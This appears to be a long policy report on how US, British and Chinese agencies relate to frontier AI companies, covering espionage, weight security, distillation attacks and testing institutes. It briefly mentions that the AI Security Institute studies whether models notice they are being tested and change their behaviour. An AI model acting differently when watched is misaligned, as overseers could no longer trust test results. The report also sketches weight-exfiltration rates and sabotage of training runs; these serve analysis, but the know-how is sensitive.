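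They also declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. Without the dates, outsiders cannot check the claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", or tell how much of the work came after the NSA's reported request.

The headline on Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, described the companies as restricting access to cryptographic research. They had restricted access only to findings, so they may have continued the research at full speed. But they also promised more safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks. If the internal safeguards stop most employees from doing such work and exempt a few, the result, even without a declared pause, would be close to the small team that the NSA reportedly wanted.

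In their statement, the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This reads like a polite refusal, since they would have had little reason to include it if no one had suggested slowing down.

The NSA did not address the request itself in its December 8 rebuttal, which Barrett reported, so the request remains probable but unconfirmed. Whether either company complied is unknown.

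### The models that officials reportedly rejected

In the same article, VandeHei makes the broader claim that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". Executive Order 14409 gives no one the authority to reject a model, so if this is true, a voluntary testing programme has become compulsory in practice.

The claim is also the least supported in his article. He names no model, company, date or source. "Rejected" could mean that officials talked a company out of releasing a model, turned one down for their own use, or kept it from the trusted partners.

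Officials can hold a model back. Straight Arrow reports that a Trump administration directive blocked foreign nationals from using Mythos, including those at Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Such an order can have much of the effect of a ban, because a company that sells a model over the internet can't easily tell which users are foreign, and many of its own researchers may be foreign too.

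Informal pressure would leave even less trace. If worried White House officials called a company, it might delay a model and describe the delay as its own decision, which could be partly true. This makes VandeHei's claim plausible but very hard to check. A company would probably have to confirm it, and doing so could damage its relations with the government.

### An agency with two interests

Because the NSA both breaks and protects codes, it has to choose between warning people about a new weakness and keeping quiet. The reported request to confine the research to a few people serves both jobs. It makes the research harder for China to steal, and it lets the NSA learn of each new attack while hardly anyone else knows. We therefore can't tell from the request which motive was stronger.

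The agency's other actions in 2026 mostly favour defence. Before the December alarm, NSA (2026) announced measures to protect national security systems from quantum computers. Its public warning came sooner than even the companies had expected, according to VandeHei, and repeated the advice to adopt methods that the secret findings don't affect. If the agency had mainly wanted to exploit the weaknesses, it would have had good reason to say nothing.

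There are also reasons to be suspicious of the NSA. According to Faisal, the Times reported that the agency had spent months using AI to stress-test cryptographic standards and was guarding the results closely. If so, it was asking the companies to stop a kind of research that it was doing itself. Even after the warning, many foreign governments and companies will take years to change their encryption, and the NSA could read their traffic until they do. No public evidence shows that it plans to do this, but cryptographers look for such a plan because of the agency's history, including the short DES key of the 1970s.

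In *The New Crypto Wars*, the industry analyst Hinchcliffe (2026) argues that the proper response is faster defence and accountable institutions, not "a permanent monopoly over discovery". A six-month pause while banks and hospitals replace their encryption would not be permanent, unlike an indefinite rule that only people the NSA supervises may study the subject. It is unclear from the press reports which of these the agency wanted.

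### Would slowing the research buy time?

Goldwasser won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution in disclosing discoveries, since the owners of vulnerable systems need time to fix them, but opposes slowing the discoveries themselves. The reported request combines the two. Goldwasser also welcomes closer work between the companies and national security agencies. She argues that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical idea will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

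Replacing encryption is slow, which strengthens the case for delay. Some equipment can't take new software, so its owner has to find it and buy a replacement. Until the encryption is replaced, there is no remedy for a new attack. An attack that a company discovers could also be stolen, even if the company never publishes it.

A simple rule helps to compare the two positions. Data is at risk if:

years it must stay secret + years until its owner changes the encryption > years until an adversary can break the old encryption

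Suppose a hospital must protect its records for 20 years and needs three years to change its encryption. If an adversary can break the old method in eight years, the last records sent under it will be exposed for 15 years. Delaying the adversary by two years would cut the exposure to 13 years, as would helping the hospital finish two years sooner.

A pause affects the right-hand side of the rule, and only if the adversary depends on American research. Stopping the work at Anthropic delays Chinese spies if they would otherwise steal the attack from there, but if Chinese researchers are about to find it anyway, a pause changes only how much warning Americans get. Research affects both sides of the rule, because it may give an adversary the attack but also gives people a reason to hurry. Both companies brought their own switch forward by years because of what they had found, and eight large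 technology companies joined the call for others to move quickly.

Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, which supports Goldwasser's argument, but less than it seems to. The two companies have similar models and computing power, and researchers with similar training, so they could be expected to make the discoveries at about the same time. Their timing is weaker evidence of how close a Chinese laboratory is. The NSA may know that from its own spying. If it does, it has better grounds than anyone for deciding whether to ask for a delay, but it can't publish them without revealing how it knows.

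Outside experts therefore have to take a good deal on trust. According to VandeHei, the companies reported their progress to CAISI as well as the NSA, which would make that trust easier. CAISI's parent, NIST, writes encryption standards and collects no intelligence, so it has no reason to want a weakness left open. Reporting to both agencies gives the public some protection against the NSA's interest in breaking codes, provided that CAISI is free to say so when it disagrees. The reports that Senator Budd wrote about in June suggest that it may not be.

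## How do agencies protect AI companies, share secrets with them and spy on foreign rivals?

The American agencies that test AI companies' models and restrain their research also help the companies keep out foreign spies. Under NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, the agencies are to offer the companies warnings, staff vetting and help securing data centres. The CIA reportedly also gives leading companies secret intelligence about China's AI work, which appears to break a long-standing American rule against spying to benefit businesses.

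### What a foreign service would want

| Target | What the thief gains | Usual route |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A working copy of the model, without the cost of training it | Hackers, or an insider with access to the servers |
| Training methods | The ability to build similar models, and later ones | An employee who copies documents, or hackers |
| The model's answers | Examples that pass on some of its abilities | Many accounts that hide who controls them |
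| People | Know-how that nobody has written down | Recruitment, pressure or a better-paid job |

A model's weights are the most complete thing a thief can steal from an AI company, and they can fit on a portable drive. A model with 1 trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief could send that over a fast office connection (1 gigabit a second) in about four and a half hours. If the company limits traffic leaving the servers that hold the weights to a hundredth of that speed, the transfer takes 18 days, and the company's security staff have a much better chance of noticing. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun using such limits.

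Methods and people stay useful for longer than model weights. Tromblay (2025), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, calls insiders the most damaging route for Chinese economic espionage. Hacking is also common. The Washington Times (2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that hackers linked to China carried out more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted attacks on technology companies. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and its figure doesn't show how many succeeded.

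In July 2026 several former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American counter-intelligence (catching foreign spies) had not kept up. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, as saying that China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said the focus on terrorism after 2001 had drawn people away from tracking Chinese spies.

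### The engineer who copied Google's files

The best-documented theft involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said he began copying files in 2022, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. He took thousands of pages on how Google trains large models, covering the chips and software in its data centres, but not the models' weights.

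He uploaded the files to his personal Google cloud account over about a year, then downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). By then he had founded an AI company in China and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

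In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit China's government. He upheld the theft counts, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding is appealing the remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

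The ruling weakens the case as evidence of Chinese state espionage, though officials and commentators still cite it that way. The case is better evidence of poor security, since even a disorganised thief took the files and went undetected for more than a year. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four entities linked to MiraclePlus, a Beijing investor in start-ups, under a law that covers serious theft of trade secrets whether or not a government is behind it.

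Lotz mentions a more prominent case that remains unresolved, a December 2026 scandal involving Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, and a suspected Chinese spy. Huang has denied sharing company secrets.

### Copying a model through its answers

In a distillation attack, the copier asks a strong model a very large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This doesn't require breaking into anything. Developers routinely distill their own models, and other people's when the owner allows it. Distillation becomes an "attack" when the copier breaks the owner's terms and hides its identity.

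In February 2026, according to Just Security, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which is hard to distinguish from a busy customer's usage. OpenAI separately told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

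The government followed with the same accusation on April 23, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns, mostly based in China. He said the campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns* reports that the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

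The most detailed official account is an advisory that the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published on September 8. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the advisory names six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, and alleges that Moonshot alone copied from 18 American models. The agencies say the copiers spread their requests across many accounts, cloud services and resellers so that no single American company could see the whole pattern. They also say that distillation is "the core" of these companies' strategy, and that Beijing tacitly encourages but does not direct it.

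The benefit of the copying is less certain. If each of the 16 million answers ran to 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what Meta used to train Llama 3. That is far too little to replace the first stage of training. It could still be very valuable later, when developers train a model on good answers, which takes much less text. Chinese developers therefore still have to do most of the work to build a model, but they may skip some of the most expensive experiments.

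CNAS (2026), a Washington defence think tank, argues that each round of copying gives Chinese developers lasting gains just as AI is beginning to speed up AI research. This argument is strongest if the copied abilities help those developers do original research, because a developer that relied entirely on copying would always lag behind those it copied.

The American companies are not ideally placed to complain, since authors, artists and publishers are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission. They also have a commercial interest in complaining, because the accused companies are their competitors.

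### How secure are the weights?

In 2024 the research institute RAND published the standard scale for judging how well a company protects its model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a company could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate budget for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
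| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang, or an insider | $1 million |
| 4 | A leading intelligence service on a routine operation | $10 million |
| 5 | The same service on a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

RAND judged that no company could yet reach level 5, and that getting there would require help from government. The companies publish too little for outsiders to say with confidence which level each has reached. The protections Anthropic announced in May 2025 were aimed roughly at level 3 and explicitly did not cover states that single out the company. Security Management reported that in April 2026 Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos, a model it was withholding from the public. Using a model without permission is much less serious than stealing its weights, but the claims, if true,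 suggest that Anthropic's control over access was imperfect.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the House Intelligence Committee in 2026 that the leading AI companies face foreign states whose capabilities "no private company can match". Feith's *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* argued for more government help, but RAND had already reached a similar conclusion, that it would be unwise to assume any company could stop a top-priority Chinese operation.

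### The help on offer

Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 gave agencies until October 3 to form partnerships with "willing" companies. They work through the AI Security Center, which the NSA set up in 2023 to find weaknesses in AI systems and help American organisations fix them. In the White House text, the help may include:

- intelligence on threats, such as which foreign hackers are targeting a company and how they work;
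- joint exercises in which friendly attackers try to break in;
- help with vetting staff;
- research on security that companies can't do alone;
- better physical and digital protection for data centres;
- technical support like that given to weapons manufacturers.

Threat intelligence is probably the most useful of these, because the NSA can watch foreign hackers prepare an attack before the target sees anything. It also helps against distillation. One company may see only a few hundred suspicious accounts, while an agency that hears from several companies can connect them. In his April memo, Kratsios promised this kind of sharing. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese developers.

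The NSA said on December 8 that it was already working with AI companies so that they could develop their technology "at full speed with confidence". It did not say which companies it was helping or how. Defense One reported that, as of July, the White House had not set up a counter-intelligence framework for AI like the one that protects quantum computing research.

### What a company gives up

A company risks very little by accepting a warning about hackers, but an agency that secures its network also learns how the network is built. After the Snowden leaks, customers abroad may dislike the NSA helping to protect an American company's data centres. The NSA also buys from these companies and judges which models are dangerous. A company that depends on the agency for protection will find it harder to refuse its other requests.

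Vetting can lead companies to dismiss innocent staff. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, three of whom work for a foreign service. A check that wrongly flags 2% of honest staff will flag about 100 innocent people, many of them probably born in China or with family there. The evidence may be classified, so the company can't assess it. It can dismiss or move people on the agency's word, or ignore a warning that might be right. Most managers would act on the warning, which would give the agency a say over staffing without any legal power to dismiss anyone. The companies would also lose good researchers, since foreigners do a large share of the work at the frontier.

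More formal control may follow. *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, says the NSA is considering two rules. One would require government security clearances for staff working on sensitive AI-driven cryptography, and the other would give the agency a first look at important code-breaking results. The story also refers to reports that the companies had already paused such work under NSA pressure. The clearance rule would exclude most foreign researchers and let the government decide who could work in one part of a private laboratory.

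Feith proposes voluntary help at first, with "stronger obligations" once a company receives classified information or sensitive contracts. Those obligations are a reasonable condition for sharing secrets, but a company should consider them before it accepts the early help.

NSPM-11's rule on ending contracts with uncooperative companies allows exceptions for certain reasons, including sharing threat intelligence. An agency could therefore punish a company by no longer buying from it, but continue to warn it about Chinese hackers.

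### The CIA's secret briefings

The CIA reportedly briefs AI companies on their rivals, which is different from helping the companies protect themselves. According to TechSpot, citing a Washington Post report of December 8, a former official said a new unit inside the CIA runs the briefings. A current and a former official said the briefings go to the main developers of language models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The Post could not confirm which companies take part or how detailed the material is, and the CIA declined to comment. The current official said Congress had been told about the programme.

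The level of detail decides how serious a change this is.

| What the CIA might tell a company | How far it departs from past practice |
|---|---|
| Which of the company's secrets Chinese spies want | Very little, since agencies already give such warnings |
| How far a Chinese developer has got, and where it is stuck | Considerably, because this helps the company plan |
| How a Chinese developer solved a technical problem | Completely, because this is a trade secret |

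Political Wire quotes the Post as saying that the briefings "appear to break" with the policy against passing foreign trade secrets to American companies. Outsiders don't know what the CIA shares, so they cannot confirm a break.

### Why American agencies avoided spying for business

For decades, presidents and CIA directors held that spies should protect the nation and not help particular firms make money. They also worried about fairness, because an agency with a stolen design would have to choose which American company received it. In 2014, President Obama put in writing that agencies may not collect trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage. President Biden repeated the rule in his 2022 order on signals intelligence.

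The rule restricts only the purpose of collection, so government lawyers could argue that the CIA gathered the material for national security and only later found that companies could use it. Biden's order also covers only electronic interception, not reports from human sources, on which the CIA relies heavily. The agency would not explain how the briefings fit with the order.

Supporters of a change argue that the old distinction between security and commerce no longer works for AI. The same model can write advertisements and find holes in military networks, and the government doesn't build such models itself. American officials say that Chinese spies have passed stolen American technology to Chinese firms for years, so American companies are competing against a state. The CIA also set a precedent during the Cold War, when it stole plans for Soviet weapons and gave them to American manufacturers,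 who used them to design better aircraft and missiles. But those manufacturers were building weapons for the government, while OpenAI and Google sell most of their products to the public. A secret that helps them keep ahead of China also gives them an advantage over smaller American companies.

Favouritism is therefore the most immediate risk. The list names five large companies, and a start-up or a university that publishes its models would probably get nothing. Officials could also reward companies that cooperate, or cut off one that had annoyed them. Anthropic would be the obvious target, because the Department of War still labels it a supply-chain risk, but its place on the list suggests that officials haven't cut it off.

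Retaliation is harder to predict. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. American officials have accused China of breaking that promise, but the accusation carries less weight if Washington does something similar. Beijing could use the briefings to justify more theft or to punish American companies in China. Allies with AI companies of their own may wonder whether the United States will spy on those companies too, although France and Israel have reportedly spied on American firms.

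The danger to sources is more concrete. If the CIA tells a company that a certain Chinese method failed, and the company suddenly drops the same method, Chinese investigators may ask who knew about the failure. The CIA is also sending secrets to companies whose staff, the NSA says, are being targeted by foreign spies. The CIA can reduce the risk by briefing only a few cleared executives and leaving out technical details, but then the engineers who could use the information won't have it.

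The briefings could also change how fast the companies develop AI. An executive who hears in a secure room that China is six months behind can't check this with outside experts. The company could cut safety tests to stay ahead if the briefing is mistaken or exaggerated, though an accurate briefing could show that the company has time to be careful.

### Foreign AI as a target

Section 4(e) of NSPM-11 will give the agencies more to share. It instructs the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens American security. This includes chips, data centres, models, uses of AI and government policy. The section also covers threats to "economic security, and strategic competitiveness", so it can apply to ordinary commercial rivals. The State Department is to plan how to share findings with allies. The section doesn't mention companies,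 so it neither authorises nor forbids the CIA's briefings.

American spies have less reason to steal model weights than Chinese spies do, because many Chinese developers publish theirs. They would be more interested in unreleased models, military uses and the supply of chips. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, may produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026. If that is right, Washington could learn more about China's prospects from a few secret production figures than from the weights of any one model.

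### Deterrence by sabotage

Spies who can get into a rival's laboratory can also damage it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the threat of such sabotage could keep the peace, an idea it calls "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

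"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that governments have a strong reason to cripple a rival's project if it comes close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A country that kept control of such AI might be able to dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger. Rivals might start by having hackers or insiders quietly spoil training runs, then attack power and cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. Since each side can foresee this, neither should try to race ahead alone. The paper argues that a weak form of this deterrence already exists, and opposes a crash state project on that basis. To make the deterrence more stable, it recommends that governments spell out which steps would provoke which response, build data centres away from cities, and agree on ways to inspect one another's projects.

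Critics' main objection to the plan is that nobody knows at what point a government should attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a dangerous training run looks much like a safe one from outside, and a breakthrough may come from a better method rather than a larger data center. A government could attack too early, on a false alarm, or too late.

Sabotage may also achieve little. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so a wrecked run can restart from the last good copy. Power is a weak point because one fault can affect many data centres at once, but they may have backup power. Feith describes a fault on a Virginia transmission line in July 2026 that made data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts switch to their backup generators within a short time. The grid's voltage swung as far away as Chicago, but there was no blackout.

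Bombing would do more lasting damage, but it would be an act of war against a country that may have nuclear weapons. The deterrent works only if a government believes that its rival would go that far over a computer project, and it might not. One possible reply is that a state facing permanent domination would take great risks, and would try quieter forms of sabotage first. That makes the threat more believable, but a well-run company can recover from quiet sabotage.

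The theory is also in tension with the protection that the NSA now offers. Deterrence requires each side to see roughly what the other is building and to be able to stop it. Better security makes a company's weights harder to steal, but it also makes the company's progress harder for a rival to watch, and a rival government that can no longer watch may assume the worst.

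## How do Britain and China join their agencies to AI development?

Britain relies mostly on companies' consent for access to their models, and on judges to check what data its agencies keep. Chinese law requires every company to help the intelligence services, and no independent court can exempt a company that objects. But Chinese agencies can use strong domestic models, while Britain depends largely on American ones, and in 2026 the US government showed that it could cut off access to them.

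### Britain's bulk personal datasets

A bulk personal dataset is a large set of records about people, most of whom are of no interest to an intelligence agency. Examples include passport files, travel records and telephone directories. GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 all hold such datasets. MI5 works against threats inside Britain, and MI6 runs human sources abroad. The government asked Lord Anderson, a barrister, to examine proposed changes to the law. In *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (Anderson, 2023), he writes that the agencies have relied on bulk personal datasets for more than a century, though the public learned of this only in 2015.

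The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 required the agencies to get a warrant to keep or examine a dataset. It did not limit how they acquire one, which they do both openly and covertly. Under a "double lock", a minister must authorise each warrant and a senior judge, called a Judicial Commissioner, must approve it. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records that Judicial Commissioners considered 159 dataset warrants in 2024 and refused one. Most of these warrants covered a whole class of datasets, so the number of datasets is unknown.

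### How AI helped to change the law

The agencies argued that the rules treated an online encyclopaedia much like a file of medical records. At MI5, the median time to get a new warrant was over three months. Much of their case concerned training AI. Developers try one training set after another to see which works, but the agencies had to wait for permission to use common datasets that their commercial partners could use freely. Officials also had to check each dataset for sensitive material, which is hardly possible with text from billions of web pages. Anderson heard that bright data scientists, who are hard to recruit, were baffled and frustrated at spending months getting permission to use standard training data.

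The agencies were already training models. GCHQ had used bulk datasets to build a search tool that finds relevant documents in a foreign language, even if the analyst can't read it. MI5 described training software to spot guns in photographs.

Other arguments were unrelated to AI. British intelligence officers working beside soldiers overseas could not accept a dataset that the soldiers had lawfully obtained, because only the officers needed a warrant. Anderson found the operational case "compelling" and supported lighter rules for data that carries little expectation of privacy. MI5 and MI6 estimated that about 20% of their datasets would qualify, and GCHQ estimated about 8%.

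### Who approves a dataset now

The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* (2024) created the lighter rules, which took effect that October. They apply to data in which people could have "no, or only a low, reasonable expectation of privacy". Officials must consider all the circumstances, including what the data is, whether the people in it made it public or agreed to its release, and how widely known it already is. A hacked file on an obscure website should therefore not qualify for the lighter rules, even though anyone could download it.

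The head of the agency, or an official acting for the head, grants the authorisation, and a Judicial Commissioner must approve it. In urgent cases the agency can start before the commissioner approves, and the commissioner has three working days to decide. The agency can also ask a commissioner to approve a category of datasets, such as news articles, and then add datasets to it without asking the commissioner again.

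Anderson had made his support conditional on a judge's approval, because an agency will always have an interest in classifying data as needing lighter safeguards. Parliament accepted that condition. He also wanted a minister to authorise each category and the agency to notify a judge of each dataset it added, but section 2 of the Act requires neither. The judge's review is also narrower than before, covering only whether the privacy test is met. The agency decides for itself whether it needs the data and whether using it is proportionate. Ministers receive yearly reports on the datasets, and Parliament's intelligence committee receives reports on the categories.

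### What the critics said

The campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International told Anderson that even the old safeguards were "wholly inadequate". Privacy International added that no change in technology since 2016 had made the rules unworkable. Its *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* argued that the draft guidance left the new regime ambiguous and open to arbitrary use. The Center for Data Innovation (2025), a think tank that usually favours lighter regulation, also wanted the guidance to give stronger examples of how the privacy test works.

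IPCO, the judges' own office, raised the most important objection for AI. The government's draft guidance suggested that an agency's purpose, such as building and testing machine learning models, could affect whether people expect privacy. IPCO agreed that purpose is relevant, but said that training a model does not by itself imply a low expectation of privacy. Depending on what the model is for, it "might actually suggest the contrary". A translation tool and a tool for identifying protesters could be trained on the same public posts, but the people who wrote them would feel very differently about the two uses. IPCO had also raised concerns about how the agencies defined the categories in their first draft applications.

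Anderson's case is strong for encyclopaedias and company registers, which anyone else may use without a warrant. It is weaker for large collections of ordinary people's posts, because the test applies to one dataset at a time. An agency can combine a harmless dataset with its secret data, and models are good at inferring private facts from public writing. The lighter rules don't cover intercepted messages, so they give GCHQ no new freedom to train models on them.

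Further rules took effect in April 2025 for datasets that an agency searches on someone else's computers. Searching them still requires the double lock. IPCO warns that auditing these searches may be technically impossible in many cases, and that the agencies don't want to leave a trail that would show the data's owner whom they are looking for.

### The AI Security Institute

Britain's public testing of frontier models takes place outside the intelligence agencies. The government founded the AI Security Institute in November 2023, and the institute says it has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. *Machinery of Government changes*, a July 2026 fact sheet, announced its move from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

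Companies give the institute access to models before release. Its staff measure what the models can do, try to get past their safeguards, and report weaknesses to the developer. In one test, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster. The institute also studies whether models notice that they are being tested and change their behaviour, which would make all its other results less reliable.

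It publishes many of its methods and findings, whereas the NSA's benchmark is classified. In April 2026 it evaluated Anthropic's Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

But the institute can't compel anyone to take part. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the institute relies on the companies' goodwill and that its access to unreleased models has been under threat. This gives it a reason to avoid criticizing them publicly. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

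The American government can also interrupt the institute's work. The Trump administration's directive on Mythos had shut out the institute's staff along with other foreigners. On October 12, ministers said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The wording suggests that Britain needed Washington's cooperation as well as the companies'. In the same announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called on developers not to release systems whose risks they couldn't control, but the institute has no power to stop a release.

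### Its links with GCHQ

The clearest link between Britain's intelligence agencies and the AI Security Institute has been Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, who was the institute's interim director in the first half of 2026. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell had taken over as directors by the time of their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Some of the institute's policy and operations staff also come from the national security community.

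The National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, is the institutional link between Britain's intelligence agencies and AI development. The centre and the AI Security Institute are working out how Britain should respond if AI agents cause a serious incident. The *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* also lists the centre among the government experts who coordinate on the security risks.

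None of this shows that GCHQ has access to the unreleased models that companies lend for testing, though it might benefit from what the testers learn. IPCO, a judge-led body, oversees how GCHQ decides whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for spying, so it could ask what happened to a flaw that an AI model found.

### Agreements with the companies

The British government's published agreements with AI companies are mostly broad statements of intent. It signed one with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July, and neither was legally binding. The OpenAI agreement mentioned defence and security among the possible uses. The AI Security Institute also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company.

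Computing contracts come closer to secret work. In September 2025 Google Cloud announced a £400 million contract with Britain's Ministry of Defence to provide a cloud service, cut off from the internet, for security and analysis. This is a military contract for storage and software, and it doesn't show that GCHQ, MI5 or MI6 runs Google's best model. The agencies have published no agreements with frontier AI companies like the Pentagon's, but they rarely discuss their suppliers and may well have some.

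### What Chinese law allows

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets the intelligence services request that help. Anyone who obstructs their lawful work can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. Other laws require network operators to give the police and security services technical support, and companies to hand over data for national security investigations.

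Lawyers disagree about how far Chinese officials can compel companies to help them. In 2018 Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, argued on behalf of the telecoms company Huawei that no Chinese law let officials order a manufacturer to install a back door. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that the exact wording of the law matters little, because a company has no independent court in which to resist the security services. Clarke's argument is stronger, because the phrase "in accordance with the law" protects a company only if someone can enforce it against the state.

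The law would therefore make it very hard for an AI company to refuse a request, but it doesn't show that any particular company has received one.

### China's data and how officials use it

The Chinese state can connect an unusual amount of data to named people. Citizens need an identity number to buy a SIM card, take a train or check into a hotel, and police run huge networks of cameras. In 2022 an anonymous seller offered what they said was a Shanghai police database on a billion people. Reporters called some of the people listed in a sample and confirmed their details, but nobody established the database's full size. In Xinjiang, where the state has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs, Human Rights Watch found that a police system flagged people for ordinary behaviour such as using too much electricity.

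Those cases show collection and older kinds of analysis. The evidence on language models is newer and more mixed:

- *The party's AI*, a 2025 study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes the spread of AI through Chinese policing, courts and prisons.
- TechCrunch reported in March 2025 on a leaked set of 133,000 examples for a language model that flagged politically sensitive posts. The records referred to "public opinion work", a term for censorship and propaganda, but did not identify the system's owner.
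- OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user wanted help planning a system to compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs with police records. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone built it.
- In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. The official gave little evidence that outsiders could check.

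Together, these sources make it very likely that Chinese police and censors use language models. They don't show how well the systems work, or that the state has trained a frontier model on its police files. OpenAI's evidence is also biased, because it covers only officials careless enough to use an American chatbot and misses those who run a Chinese model on their own machines.

### Controls on researchers and exports

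In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and, on their return, tell officials what they had done and whom they had met. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal secrets or that US authorities might detain them. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

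Both accounts relied on unnamed sources, and neither described a published rule. Many Chinese AI researchers still work and publish abroad, so the controls seem to apply to only a few valuable people. For them, an informal instruction may be as effective as a ban. Such an instruction also gives the security services a regular reason to question the people who know most about the companies' work.

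The export controls that China proposed on October 16, 2026 would give officials formal power over AI companies. According to AsiaOne, the draft lists 23 AI technologies and covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website. It exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, so the government would learn of these deals even before it gains the power to forbid them under the new list.

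### Compared with the United States

| | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company refuse? | Yes, at a price, as Anthropic found | It can refuse testing, but not a valid surveillance order | The law gives it almost no grounds to |
| Can a court or regulator see the arrangement? | Sometimes, usually because a company sues | Judges oversee the agencies' data and related AI, but not testing agreements | No independent one can |
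| Does the agency depend on foreign models? | No, but it depends on private ones | Probably, for the most capable | Less than Britain does |

Britain relies on companies' goodwill except in surveillance, where it can compel them to help. In early 2025 the Washington Post reported that the government had secretly ordered Apple to provide a way into customers' encrypted backups. The law forbids a company to reveal such an order. Apple withdrew the feature from British customers and went to a tribunal, which refused to keep the existence of the case secret. Anderson notes that the legal term "telecommunications operator" now covers carmakers and hotel chains, so it may also cover a chatbot company. But these powers exist to obtain people's communications, and using them to demand a model's weights would be a large and untested step.

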